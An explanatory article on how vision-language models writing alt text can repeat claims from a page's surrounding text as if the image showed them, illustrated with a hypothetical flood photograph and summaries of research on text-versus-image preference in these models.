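# AI image descriptions that repeat the surrounding text instead of describing the image

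## What alt text is for, and how surrounding text can take the image's place

Alt text, short for alternative text, is text that an author attaches to an image on a web page to stand in for it. Sighted visitors rarely see it unless the image fails to load. Blind and low-vision visitors get it from a screen reader, a program that speaks the words on a page or sends them to a braille display. Microsoft's *Alt text that informs* explains that a screen reader can present an image only if it has alt text. A blind reader therefore often has no other way to find out what the alt text omits or gets wrong.

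Few images come with adequate alt text. Stanford HAI's *Creating a More Accessible Internet* (2022) cites a count in which fewer than 6% of the images on English-language Wikipedia had any, and notes that alt text elsewhere may contain only a file name or the photographer's name. Software now fills part of this gap, including on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn and in Microsoft Office, according to the American Foundation for the Blind's essay *Beyond Alt Text* (2025). Older systems recognised objects and listed them as tags, such as "a person, shoes, a tree". One blind interviewee in Microsoft's research responded to such a list by asking whether the person was wearing anything besides the shoes. Kapur and Kreiss (2024) note in *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences* that newer description generators are vision-language models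 (VLMs). A VLM takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can write a whole sentence about a picture, and a developer can also give it the page on which the picture appears.

That last option can produce two kinds of description. The model writes a context-free description from the image alone, and a context-aware description from the image and its surrounding text, meaning the words near it on the page (the headline, the article or post, the caption and any existing alt text). The surrounding text can help, but it can also lead the model to take a claim from the page and present it as something in the picture.

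### Why the page matters to the description

A maple leaf may stand for Canada or illustrate the leaf of a tree. WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, uses this example to argue that recognising what an image depicts is not enough to work out what it means on a page. The same holds for a photograph of a person. On a shopping site the clothes matter most, while in a news story the reader wants to know who the person is. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Elisa Kreiss and colleagues, 2022) draws this contrast from earlier interviews.

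Pages of the same type can also need different descriptions of the same image. Stanford HAI gives the example of a photograph described as "a soccer team playing on a field", which could appear in an article about cooperation, the players' unusual hairstyles, or advertising in stadiums. The description would be accurate but not very useful in any of them. A better one would describe how the players work together, their hair, or the advertisements around the field, depending on the article. All of these details are visible in the photograph, and the article only helps the writer decide which to mention.

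Writers who select details of an image to suit a page can easily start adding details the image doesn't show. Texas Tech University's *The Alt Text Decision Process*, a guide for people who write alt text by hand, offers two model texts for one photograph of a server rack. The text for a student brochure describes a student connecting a cable in a modern data center. The text for an incident report describes rack E-12 with a red error light blinking on one of the storage arrays. Most of these details come from the photograph, but a still photograph cannot show that a light is blinking, and unless the number is legible on the rack, "E-12" came from the incident report. The alt text is still acceptable, and an engineer reading the report would want the rack number, but the wording doesn't distinguish what the photograph shows from what the writer already knew.

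### What 28 blind and low-vision people asked for

*Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions to Satisfy the Information Wants of People* (2021) is the most direct study of how context changes what people want from a description. Stangl, Verma and colleagues interviewed 28 people who are blind or have low vision. They analyzed scenarios, each pairing a source (where someone encounters the image) with an information goal (what that person is trying to find out).

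Stangl and colleagues used five images and five scenarios: learning about working conditions from a news site, buying a gift from an online shop, finding out what a friend has been doing on social media, planning a trip from a travel site, and sharing a personal photo. Each participant considered every image in every scenario, for a total of 25 answers per person and 700 overall. Since the images stayed the same, any difference between a participant's news answers and shopping answers has to come from the scenario.

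The answers differed by scenario. For the news site, participants prioritized people's activities and the attributes of the work setting. In the shop, they asked about things they could buy, including the styling of furniture and the characteristics of food. On social media, they wanted to know the poster's intent and the relationships between people, and for the trip they wanted geography and landscape. In all five scenarios, they wanted some of the same details, including people's identities or names, their clothing style, the type and name of the place, and what was happening. Stangl and colleagues propose such details as a "minimum viable" description, to which a writer or a system would add what is needed for the scenario.

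An earlier interview study led by Abigale Stangl, also with 28 participants, compared seven types of source. According to Microsoft, the study found that people might want the setting described when a person's photo appears in a news story, and more about the person's looks, including race, perceived gender and attractiveness, when it appears on a social or dating site. One participant wanted to know the race and gender of the board members pictured on an employer's site, to help judge whether the company valued a diverse workplace. This evidence is weaker than the 2021 study's, because the earlier study's table of preferences includes any detail that at least one participant called important.

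The two studies make a good case against one fixed description per image, and Stanford HAI reports that later work found blind readers prefer descriptions that take context into account. The studies give weaker support for letting a model borrow freely from the page's text. Stangl told CU Boulder (2021) that the team gave participants "as much information as possible" about the five images and only then asked what they would like to know in each scenario. Participants were therefore choosing among facts the researchers had supplied, whereas a system that reads a social media post has only the poster's text to supply such facts.

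Participants asked for several details that a photograph seldom contains, such as a stranger's name, the town where a street is located, the taste of food, and the photographer's intent. For a system trying to supply these details, the surrounding text is the obvious source and often the only one.

### What the W3C advises

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the main standards for the web, tells authors to fit alt text to the page. Its *Tips and Tricks* asks for the most concise description possible of the image's purpose, and suggests that authors imagine reading the page aloud over the phone to someone who needs to understand it. *Decorative images*, also from W3C, says that only the author can judge whether an image is informative or decorative, based on the reason for including it on that page.

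If adjacent text already describes a picture well enough, a web author can give the picture an empty alt attribute, which causes screen readers to skip it. W3C's *Decorative Images* illustrates this with a photograph of a sleeping dog, and a draft of the same tutorial warns that needless alt text adds "audible clutter" to what a screen reader speaks. A small detail can decide whether a picture needs alt text. *When can a web author use null alt text* reproduces another example from the tutorial, a picture of a dog beside a passage about off-duty guide dogs. The picture's alt text mentions the bell on the dog's collar. Because the passage does not mention the bell, the picture adds information and needs alt text. If the passage had explained the bell, the picture might have counted as redundant.

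By this reasoning, alt text should convey what the image adds to the surrounding text. W3C's *Image Alternatives*, draft guidance for a future version of the accessibility guidelines, suggests checking this by replacing the image with its text alternative and seeing whether the meaning is substantively equivalent. The draft also lists a supporting requirement that content creators can edit automatically generated descriptions.

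Someone who runs that check without looking at the picture will pass a description that merely repeats the page, because the description agrees with the text around it and the page reads smoothly. NECC's *Creating Image Text Alternatives*, a college guide that draws on W3C material, says that "you need to see the image and judge it in context."

### The Eastmere photograph

For example, someone might post that Mayor Anna Reyes is helping residents flee a dam failure in Eastmere. The attached photograph shows a woman in a red coat standing beside a parked car in a flooded street. She is the only person in the frame, and there is no dam, road sign or name badge in view.

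A context-free description might be: "A woman in a red coat stands beside a parked car in a flooded street."

A good context-aware description might be: "Floodwater covers a street. A woman in a red coat stands alone beside a parked car. It is not clear from the photo whether she is Mayor Anna Reyes."

A description that echoes the post might be: "Mayor Anna Reyes helps residents flee the dam failure in Eastmere."

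| Description | Statement | Judged from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free | The woman wears a red coat | Shown |
| Context-free | She stands beside a parked car | Shown |
| Context-free | The street is flooded | Shown |
| Context-aware | Floodwater covers the street | Shown |
| Context-aware | A woman in a red coat stands beside a parked car | Shown |
| Context-aware | She is alone in the picture | Shown |
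| Context-aware | She may or may not be Mayor Anna Reyes | Undecidable, and worded that way |
| Echo | The woman is Mayor Anna Reyes | Undecidable |
| Echo | She is helping residents flee | Contradicted |
| Echo | The place is Eastmere | Undecidable |
| Echo | A dam has failed | Undecidable |

These verdicts are only about the picture, so the description can be wrong even if everything in the post is true. The woman may be the mayor, and she may have spent the whole afternoon getting people out of their houses. "Contradicted" means only that the description says she is helping residents in this photograph, which shows her standing by a car with no residents present.

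Because everything in the description comes from the post, it also leaves out the coat, the car and the water, which were the only information the picture could have added for a blind reader.

### Text echo and what it is not

A text echo is a statement in an image description that comes from the surrounding text and is presented as something the image shows, but lacks visual evidence, meaning that nothing visible in the image supports it. An image-text mismatch occurs when a photograph doesn't show what the surrounding text says or implies it shows. The mismatch exists before a model describes the image, and a text echo is one possible result when it does.

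Ordinary hallucination can happen without any surrounding text. AFB describes it as confidently asserting details that are not present, and gives the example of a caption about people smiling at a party for a stock picture of three people in suits at a funeral. Broad definitions like this one also cover text echo, but the two are worth distinguishing because the errors have different origins. A model that sees only the Eastmere photograph might invent a dog in the car, but it would have no reason to produce the name Anna Reyes. Rewriting the post to be about a different mayor would change an echoed name, but there is no particular reason it would change the invented dog.

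True repetition differs from echo because the picture supports the statement. If the post had mentioned the flooded street and the description mentioned it again, the reader would hear the same fact twice, which is tiresome but not misleading. Automated checkers already look for a narrow form of repetition. Hack for LA's *Redundant alternative text* (2026) reproduces an alert from the WAVE accessibility tool for alt text identical to nearby text, and the suggested repair is usually an empty alt attribute. Because such an alert compares only the two texts, it cannot distinguish true repetition from false, and it may miss an echo that paraphrases the post. The repair also suits true repetition better than echo. Emptying the alt attribute of the Eastmere photograph would remove the echo, but it would also hide from a blind reader that the picture shows one woman standing alone.

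A writer who uses context properly lets the page influence which visible details to describe and how to word them. The context-aware description of Eastmere includes two details that can be seen in the image. It opens with the flood because the post is about a disaster, and it mentions that the woman is alone because readers of the post would expect other people.

*Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) lists replacing "woman" with "Mira" as one way earlier systems made descriptions more accurate and specific. This is true if something connects Mira to the figure in the picture, such as a caption that identifies her by her red coat. If the name only appears somewhere on the page, the replacement is a guess, and someone listening to the description can't tell the two cases apart.

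A writer can still include information from outside the picture, provided the wording makes its origin clear. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) labels sentences about image content separately from sentences of "external information", or facts not found directly in the image, and one answer may contain both. "The post is about Mayor Anna Reyes" would be labeled external information. "Mayor Anna Reyes stands beside a parked car" uses the same name but reads as a description of what the image shows.

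## How page text enters a description system

A model can repeat the text of a post only if it receives that text. Before the model writes anything, a developer decides how much of the page to send it, whether to sort that text first, and how to choose among several possible descriptions. Some of these decisions make the model more likely to repeat the text, even if it is good at recognising what is in a picture.

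In *Alt-Text with Context*, Srivatsan, Florez and colleagues (2023) gave their model each image along with one tweet, the one it was posted with. By their count, as many as 98% of images on Twitter had no alt text even after the site let users write it, and they hoped the tweet would help software write the missing alt text. One of their examples is a photograph of election flyers, which a system given only the image could easily mistake for books. The tweet makes clear that they are flyers, so a model given the tweet can use the right word.

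### Joining a tweet to a picture

The system starts with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. CLIP turns the picture into a list of 512 numbers, which a small neural network converts into ten vectors of 768 numbers each, the size GPT-2 uses to represent a word or part of a word. GPT-2 is a language model from 2019 that cannot take images as input, and the conversion lets it handle the picture as if it were ten extra words. The system places these vectors in front of the tweet's own words, and GPT-2 continues the sequence to produce the alt text.

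Srivatsan and colleagues trained the small network and GPT-2 on images with alt text written by Twitter users. The model estimates p(y | x, t), the probability of alt text y given image x and tweet t, and then looks for the most probable y. Training raises the probability of whatever the user wrote. If users often take a place name from their own tweets, the model learns to do the same, and the training objective does not require the image to support the alt text.

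CLIP also encodes the image before the system processes the tweet, so the tweet cannot affect which details CLIP captures. If a tweet mentions a bell on a dog's collar and the 512 numbers don't capture the bell, GPT-2's only information about the bell comes from the tweet. Srivatsan and colleagues list this separation among the limitations of their design.

### Choosing the candidate closest to the tweet

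For each image, GPT-2 generates candidate descriptions using beam search, a procedure that keeps the five most probable. The system normally outputs the top one, but Srivatsan and colleagues also tried having it output the one most similar to the tweet. They measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and adjusts for length.

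Suppose the Eastmere post reads "Mayor Anna Reyes is helping residents flee a dam failure in Eastmere", and the candidates include the three descriptions from the previous section. The echo has 11 words and shares nine of them, in order, with the 12-word post. Its score in the usual balanced form of ROUGE-L is 2 × 9 / (11 + 12), or 0.78. The context-free description shares only "a" and "in" with the post and scores 0.15. The careful context-aware description also scores 0.15, although it mentions the mayor by name. The system would output the echo whatever the photograph showed, because ROUGE-L does not use the image.

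The team included this step because a tweet may mention the things in a picture that matter most, so good alt text will probably share many words with it. That is a fair assumption when the tweet describes its picture, but the step also rewards repeating the words of tweets that don't.

Srivatsan and colleagues removed every example in which a user's alt text was identical to the tweet, but they report that the trained model still occasionally output the tweet word for word.

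### What the tweet and the picture each contributed

The team collected the dataset's 371,270 images from 21 days of English-language tweets in the summer of 2022. They kept 20,260 for testing and compared each output with the user's own alt text. Their measures include BLEU@4, which counts runs of up to four words that the two texts share, and CIDEr, which also compares runs of words but gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset. The scores below are multiplied by 100, as in the paper.

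| What the system used | BLEU@4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet, copied unchanged | 0.230 | 0.453 |
| The tweet only | 0.693 | 1.738 |
| The image only (ClipCap, trained from scratch) | 0.696 | 1.588 |
| The image and its own tweet | 1.826 | 7.661 |
| The same, choosing the candidate closest to the tweet | 1.897 | 6.791 |
| The image and a random tweet | 0.546 | 1.171 |

The copied tweet has the lowest score in both columns, which fits the team's remark that tweets generally don't describe the images they accompany.

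The model given only the tweet text scored just 0.003 lower on BLEU@4 than the model given only the image, and it scored higher on CIDEr. Any specific detail in the text-only model's descriptions came from the tweet or was a guess. A good score on either measure therefore doesn't show that a system used the image.

With both the tweet and the image as input, BLEU@4 rose to 2.6 times the image-only score and CIDEr to nearly five times. CIDEr may have risen more because it gives rare words more weight, and a tweet can supply rare words, such as the name of a town, that a system could seldom work out from the picture. The scores don't measure how many of those words the pictures supported.

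The size of the gain also depended on how the system chose its words. The models in the table can be compared because they all used the same method, beam search with a rule against repeating any three-word sequence. When the team had the two-input model choose the most probable next word each time instead, its scores dropped to 0.587 and 1.450, below the image-only model's scores in the table. The team reports that ClipCap responded similarly to such changes.

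The tweet seemed to help, but human raters saw a much smaller improvement than the fivefold rise in CIDEr would suggest. The team showed sighted crowdworkers 954 test images with their tweets and asked which of two literal descriptions was better. The raters chose the two-input model's description 44.4% of the time and the image-only model's 37.7% of the time, and otherwise judged them equal.

The random tweets provide the experiment's most useful evidence about text echo. A system that recognised and ignored irrelevant tweets would score about the same as the image-only model. The tested model scored lower on both measures, so giving it the wrong text was worse than giving it none. Srivatsan and colleagues looked at the outputs and found that the model sometimes still wrote a reasonable description, but occasionally inserted spurious details from the random tweet. They don't say how often.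 Swap tests are also based on exchanging the text in this way.

A random tweet is also an easy case, since it will usually have nothing to do with the picture. The Eastmere post is harder because a flooded street is consistent with a dam failure. The team's one precaution, replacing people's names in the training alt text with "person" to protect privacy, would help only partly. It makes the model unlikely to output "Anna Reyes", but the team did nothing similar for places or events, and they count naming places among the model's strengths.

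The team warned that using the model on a real social media site would be premature and would probably make the experience worse for blind users. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so these results are weak evidence of how often a 2026 system would make the same mistake. But they show how the mistake can arise when developers train a system to match what users wrote.

### What GPT-4V did with a whole page

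Tweets are short and usually relate to the pictures attached to them. Srivatsan and colleagues noted that their design would be hard to adapt to a long news article, where it may be unclear which passage belongs to which image. In *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, Ananya Gubbi Mohanbabu and Amy Pavel worked on that problem by building a Chrome extension. When a user clicks on an image, the extension provides a description from GPT-4V, a VLM from OpenAI, based on the image and the page around it.

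At first, GPT-4V received the image along with the page's raw HTML or the text extracted from it. The model tended to repeat the text. In one case it summarised a news article instead of describing the article's photograph.

Mohanbabu and Pavel responded by processing the text before GPT-4V used it to write a description. Their system collects the page's title, address and text, along with any alt text the image already has. Existing alt text can be a useful short description of the picture, but if another system wrote it by repeating the article, the new system receives the article's claims twice, as if from two separate sources.

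### Scoring the Eastmere post

The extension gives each piece of page text a relevance score between 0 and 1, made up of three parts:

relevance = 0.55 × proximity + 0.10 × layout + 0.35 × similarity

Proximity depends on the distance from the center of the image to the nearest edge of the text, divided by the distance to the furthest text on the page. This ratio is highest for the furthest text, so the system presumably subtracts it from one. Layout is 0.9 for text beside the image and 0.8 for text above or below it, a small difference that mostly breaks ties. Similarity is CLIP's estimate of how well the text matches the image, and the system discards any text that scores below 0.001.

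Suppose the Eastmere post sits just above its photograph, 300 pixels from the center, and the furthest text on the page is 3,000 pixels away. Its proximity is then 1 − 0.1, or 0.9, and its layout score is 0.8. If CLIP gives it a similarity of 0.30, the calculation is:

0.55 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.68

Suppose a reply 1,500 pixels below the photograph reads "That's my sister in the red coat, waiting for a tow truck." The reply is true and matches the picture better, so let its similarity be 0.36. Its total is still only 0.48 because it is further from the photograph.

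The score measures how near a text is to the picture and how much the two resemble each other, but not whether the text is true. If the post named a different mayor, proximity and layout would stay the same. CLIP similarity might change slightly, but it would not establish who was standing in the street.

### How a name reaches the description

The next steps are meant to remove text that the picture does not support. GPT-4 first guesses the site's purpose from its address, and GPT-4V uses that guess to write an initial description of the image. GPT-4V then searches this description, the title, the alt text and the scored page text for what Mohanbabu and Pavel call visually concrete text, meaning words or phrases for things that someone can clearly see in the image. It has to pair each phrase with something in the picture. Later steps merge duplicates and drop any unpaired phrases.

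This step should catch some of the unsupported details in the Eastmere post. The photograph shows no residents, so GPT-4V has nothing to pair with "helping residents flee". The step should also catch "dam failure", unless GPT-4V pairs it with the floodwater. It is less reliable for place names. Mohanbabu and Pavel illustrate the step by pairing "Rose Garden" with "flowers in the background", but flowers alone can't show which garden it is. GPT-4V could similarly pair "Eastmere" with the flooded street.

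People's names are the hardest to check in this way. Under the prompt, GPT-4V must take names from the highest-scoring text and verify that the words can be associated with something in the image. In the Eastmere case, that text contains one name, Anna Reyes, and the photograph shows one woman. GPT-4V can easily associate the two, but that doesn't show that the woman is Reyes.

The system then replaces each name with a letter. GPT-4V might write "M stands beside a parked car", and a later step would change M back to Anna Reyes. The letters allow the description to include names even though commercial models often refuse to identify people in pictures. They do not provide a second check on who is pictured, since the system has already matched M to a figure.

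GPT-4V sometimes leaves out names it should restore, so the system runs this step three times and has the model pick the best version. Under the prompt's criteria, the best version is objective and has the most visual details and named entities (names of people, places and objects). Like the ROUGE-L step, this rewards a system for including material from the page, but the description also has to contain visual details.

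The extension offers a context-free description alongside the context-aware one, which can help users notice mistakes. A user who finds "Anna Reyes" in one and "a woman" in the other could tell that the name came from the page, though not whether it was right.

### A test on 24 images

Mohanbabu and Pavel tested the system on 24 images from 24 websites, divided equally among shops, news, social media and blogs. They compared it with GPT-4V given only the image, and with GPT-4V given the image and the page's full HTML. Each method produced a long and a short description of every image, making 144 descriptions and 708 sentences in total.

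Two researchers judged the sentences without knowing which method had produced them. A sentence counted as inaccurate if it contained any error, such as the wrong number of shoes or a hat that wasn't there. Both researchers first judged the same 99 sentences, then divided up the rest. Their agreement on the shared sentences ranged from moderate to substantial.

The three methods had similar percentages of accurate sentences. The context-aware descriptions contained more names than the others, and the researchers checked the names of people and found none attached to the wrong person. These results suggest that context did not increase errors, a more modest claim than the one in Mohanbabu and Pavel's discussion, where they write that there were fewer hallucinations with context. That is still encouraging for ordinary use, and 12 blind and low-vision participants later preferred the context-aware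 descriptions most of the time.

The study is much weaker evidence about mismatches between page text and images. The researchers chose websites with varied structures and images with varied existing alt text, but they did not set out to find pages whose text was wrong about the picture. When the text is right, a model that copies a name from it will write the same sentence as a model that checks the name against the image.

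Even a random sample of this size could easily miss the problem. If one page in twenty had a mismatched image, a random sample of 24 pages would include no mismatches about 29% of the time, and usually only one or two the rest of the time. The scoring would also make a single serious mistake hard to see, because a false identification affects one sentence and counts the same as a miscounted cabinet door.

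Raw page text had caused the repetition that led Mohanbabu and Pavel to build their system, but in this test full HTML did about as well as the finished system. The new prompt may have helped, since it included an explicit instruction to describe the image using the context, or the 24 pages may rarely have caused GPT-4V to repeat their text. Either way, the test did not reproduce the original problem clearly enough to show that the extra processing solved it.

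Mohanbabu and Pavel report, without giving figures, that their system performs worse when the text is unrelated or only loosely related to the image, as on a page that advertises services with stock photos. They also expect that the system could misname people in a picture of a large group when the page mentions many people. In these cases, a test would have to separate claims in the page text from what is visible in the picture.

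### Training a model to mention its context

Droutsas, Spyridonis and colleagues (2026) at Brunel University of London used context during training in *Bridging human insight and automation*. They collected 1,208 descriptions through an online game in which 125 people wrote alt text or rated what others had written. Each image came with a short prompt giving the type of image, the type of page and its purpose, and the image's role and intention on that page. The game generated these prompts at random instead of drawing them from real pages, so a picture of an airplane might be assigned to a health website.

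The team then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small VLM, to prefer highly rated descriptions over poorly rated ones. The training data included the context prompts for one version but not the other. Both versions received a context prompt when they generated new descriptions. A researcher gave each description one point for every part of the prompt that it reflected, up to five.

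On 399 new pairs of images and prompts, the average score was 1.64 for the version trained without context and 3.22 for the version trained with it. The training clearly made the model mention its context more often. But the score does not depend on the picture, so a higher score does not mean the descriptions were more accurate.

For example, given a drawing of an airplane, the version trained without context described the drawing and its blue dashed lines, and scored 0. The other version added that the airplane was "on a health website button designed to inform and evoke compassion", and scored 5. That phrase came from the prompt, since nothing in a drawing of an airplane suggests compassion.

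In a separate experiment with an older language model, the trained model described the page as part of the scene. The untrained model described a woman on a ledge with her head tilted, while the trained model placed her on a ledge "in front of a social media page". Seventeen raters, all former players of the game, gave the first description an average of 3.12 out of 5 and the second 2.06. The raters could see that the photograph contained no such page, but a blind reader would have had only the description.

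Across 20 pairs of descriptions, the same raters gave the trained model the higher rating in 64.6% of the comparisons that were not ties. Players' own descriptions also tended to get better ratings when they reflected more of the prompt. People may well prefer alt text that fits its page, but a model that learns from their ratings can learn to mention the page without learning when the picture supports the page's claims. Droutsas and colleagues included no screen-reader users among the raters. Their prompts described types of page rather than making claims about events, so the study cannot show how the model would treat a false news post.

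### What current products take from the page

Commercial tools differ widely in how much page text they use. *Auto Alt Text*, a WordPress plugin, can generate alt text with models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or it can use the article's title without any model. For the Eastmere photograph, the title option would repeat the headline to a blind reader without describing the picture.

Some tools send the page's title to a model along with the image. AltTextLab says its plugin uses the post's title as context and adds product names and brands on shopping pages. PluginsDB lists another WordPress plugin that sends OpenAI the image's address and, if the site owner chooses, the file name, general information about the site, and the title of the post or page. By contrast, *Alt Text AI* tells users that it sends the image and the site's address to its service, and its statement does not mention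 the article's text.

Even a title alone can mislead a model, because headlines state the main claim of a story and rarely describe its photograph. "Mayor leads Eastmere evacuation" would give a model a role, a place and an event, but no visual detail, such as a red coat, to connect any of them to the woman in the picture.

AllAccessible's *Context-Aware Alt Text* describes a product that uses much more of the page, including the headings above an image and the text around it. The company argues that "a person smiling" is useless to someone who wants to know whether the person is the chief executive, a customer or a model in a stock photo. It prefers a description like "founder Maria Chen speaking at the 2026 partner summit". The photograph might show a woman speaking to an audience, but her identity and the event come from the page unless the photograph also shows a legible name and a banner.

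AllAccessible puts each of these descriptions in a queue, where the customer's staff can approve, edit or reject it before it is published. The company says that they read it "against the page". Staff who know Maria Chen can confirm that she is the woman in the photograph, which the model cannot do from page text. But, as with the W3C's replacement check, the review only works if staff look at the picture.

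## How a model decides between the text and the picture

A VLM writes a description one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At every step it gives each possible next token a probability based on the picture, the surrounding text and the words it has already written. Suppose a model has the Eastmere photograph and post and has written "A woman in a red coat is". The post makes "helping" more likely as the next word, and the photograph makes "standing" more likely.

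Full descriptions make it hard to study whether a model follows the text or the picture, because the model can word the same action in many ways or leave it out. Several research groups have instead used tasks with short answers, where they can tell which one the model followed.

### Ten models and three kinds of text

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten VLMs a picture, a question about it and some text. The pictures were everyday photographs, scanned documents, math problems with figures, and screenshots of web pages whose brand the model had to identify. The team asked each of the 5,500 questions three times, once with matching text, once with corrupted text and once with irrelevant text.

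One question asks which green vegetable is on a pizza, and the answer is pepper. The matching text mentions green pepper slices, the corrupted text mentions green broccoli florets, and the irrelevant text is a Wikipedia passage about a Kentucky politician's education. The corrupted texts usually pointed to a wrong answer. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered the photograph questions from the text alone, it got 90% right with matching text and 18% with corrupted text.

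The prompt in the main tests included a warning that the text might contain errors. Alt text tools, by contrast, often encourage the model to use the surrounding text. Mohanbabu and Pavel, for instance, told GPT-4V to use the page as context. The warning may therefore have made the models more careful with text than they would be when writing alt text.

To measure which source a model followed, Deng and colleagues had it answer each question from the image alone, from the text alone, and from both. They kept only the questions on which the image-only and text-only answers differed, and calculated the text preference ratio:

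text preference ratio = p_txt / (p_txt + p_img)

When a model is given both the text and the image, p_txt is the share of its answers that match its text-only answer, and p_img is the share that match its image-only answer. If 60 answers out of 100 follow the text, 20 follow the image and 20 follow neither, the ratio is 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%. The ratio doesn't measure whether answers are correct, because an answer counts as following the image even if the model misread the image.

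These are some of the results on VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs. The number in a name such as LLaVA-NeXT-7B is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with corrupted text | Text preference ratio with corrupted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.45% | 28.69% | 85.52% |
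| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 82.96% | 42.87% | 67.56% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.08% | 25.54% | 82.70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.82% | 51.55% | 52.42% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.51% | 50.79% | 29.22% |
| GPT-4o | 78.39% | 70.75% | 27.09% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.88% | 68.17% | 9.58% |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B could answer most of the questions from the picture, so most of its errors with corrupted text did not come from failing to recognize what was shown. A single false sentence was enough to change its answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about eight points, and Claude Sonnet's did not fall at all. Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini, cheaper models from the same two companies, did much worse than the larger models. This matters for alt text because a company describing millions of images has good reason to use a cheap model.

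The ratio is incomplete without an accuracy figure. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio close to GPT-4o's, but its accuracy fell by 35 points. Many of its answers probably matched neither the text-only answer nor the image-only one, and the ratio leaves such answers out. Misleading text can evidently make an answer wrong even when the model doesn't repeat the text.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores don't show how current products rank. The differences between tasks are more likely to last. Claude Sonnet's ratio was 3% on scanned documents and 29% on math problems, where its accuracy fell from 56.3% to 49.3%. GPT-4o's ratio ranged from under 1% on web page brands to 49% on math. A single score for how much a model relies on text would hide most of this variation.

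### Relevance, size and order

Adding text to a prompt did little harm by itself. LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 79.43% on the photographs with irrelevant passages, almost the same as without them. Random tweets, however, had hurt Srivatsan and colleagues' older system.

Deng and colleagues then chose unrelated passages that shared more words with the question. The more relevant a passage seemed, the more often models followed it, although none of the passages helped with the picture. One model, Molmo-7B-D, had a text preference ratio above 10% with the closest passages. The Eastmere post should have a stronger effect than any of these passages because it is about the photograph and offers an explanation for the flooded street.

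Text that matched the picture raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs to 92.32%. But the model followed matching and corrupted text at nearly the same rate, 86.3% and 85.5%, which suggests that it did very little to check either against the picture. A test that used only matching text would not have revealed this problem.

Larger versions of LLaVA-NeXT followed corrupted text less. The ratio fell from 85.5% at 7 billion parameters to 74.4% at 13 billion and 67.6% at 34 billion. The 13-billion version also distinguished matching from corrupted text better than the 7-billion version did, with a gap of about 12 points between the two ratios. The 34-billion version followed text less overall, but the gap stayed about the same, so it was no better at spotting false text.

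In Phi3.5, a small Microsoft model, placing the text before the image increased the text preference ratio for all three kinds of text. Deng and colleagues suggest that VLMs inherit this sensitivity to input order from the language models inside them. They tested order in only one model, so other models may respond differently. An instruction to focus on the image made only a small difference, while fine-tuning made a larger one.

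### An explanation from training data

Developers usually build a VLM by adding image input to a language model that they have already trained on a vast amount of text. Deng and colleagues argue that this imbalance may explain the preference for text. They consider a model trained on N text-only examples and M examples with images, and derive an upper limit on its expected error for each type of data. Both limits include a term for cross-modal error, which measures how far a model's error on one type of data can differ from its error on the other. The size of that term depends on the mix:

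- for data with images: N / (N + M) × cross-modal error
- for text-only data: M / (N + M) × cross-modal error

With 99 text-only examples for every example with an image, the multiplier is 0.99 for data with images and 0.01 for text, so the model's guarantee is much weaker for images. The team reasons that the model may learn to favor the source it handles better.

The reasoning is plausible, but the theorem doesn't fully support it, because it sets only an upper limit on the error. The actual error could be small even if the limit is high. When the text and picture conflict, a model that handles pictures poorly could also give an answer that follows neither, as models often did on questions where Deng and colleagues found them uncertain from both sources. And the imbalance alone can't explain why Claude Sonnet did so well, unless its developer used far more image data than the others did.

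### Models that follow the picture when asked about the caption

If training on text always made text the stronger source, models should have no trouble reporting what a caption says. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) also used question answering to test this in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*. They paired pictures with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked either what was in the picture or what the caption said. They tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on five image collections.

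Two of the models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, lost far more accuracy when reporting captions than when reporting pictures. In most of the errors, the model gave the label from the wrong source, so when asked about the caption, it would typically name the animal in the picture. Such a model would be unlikely to produce a text echo, but it could also miss useful context. For example, it might mistake Srivatsan and colleagues' election flyers for books despite the tweet.

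The other two models followed the text in some image collections. LLaVA-1.5 did so on ImageNet100, a set of general photographs, and on bird pictures whose captions gave the wrong color. When asked what was in the picture, Qwen2.5-VL was right 91.7% of the time on Pascal VOC but only 34.5% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, so weak visual evidence may partly explain the low score.

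Hua and colleagues present these results as a qualification of the claim that VLMs have blind faith in text. This is fair, because a preference for text in some models and tasks is not a general rule. But Deng's team always asked for the answer based on the picture, whereas Hua's team sometimes asked for the one based on the caption, and only questions about the caption can reveal that a model is neglecting text.

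### What the model still has when it answers wrongly

Hua and colleagues tested whether a model gives wrong answers because it has lost information about the picture by the time it answers. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the model's internal numbers. On Pascal VOC, the probes recovered both the picture's label and the caption's label with high accuracy, whichever one the question asked for. Another probe detected whether the picture and caption matched, and its accuracy approached 100% in the model's last layers.

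A model can therefore contain the information that a post and a photograph disagree and still repeat the post's version in its description. As the team acknowledges, the model doesn't necessarily use information detected by a probe. Telling a cat from a dog is also much easier than working out that a woman standing by a car is not helping anyone.

To see which source was more prominent inside the model, the team next sorted its internal states into clusters and checked whether these matched the picture labels or the caption labels better. For Qwen2.5-VL on CIFAR-100, another set of tiny pictures, the clusters matched the captions even when the question was about the picture, and the model answered only 31.4% of those questions correctly. On Pascal VOC, the clusters matched whichever source the question asked about. Across all the models and collections, the prominence of the requested source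 correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.94).

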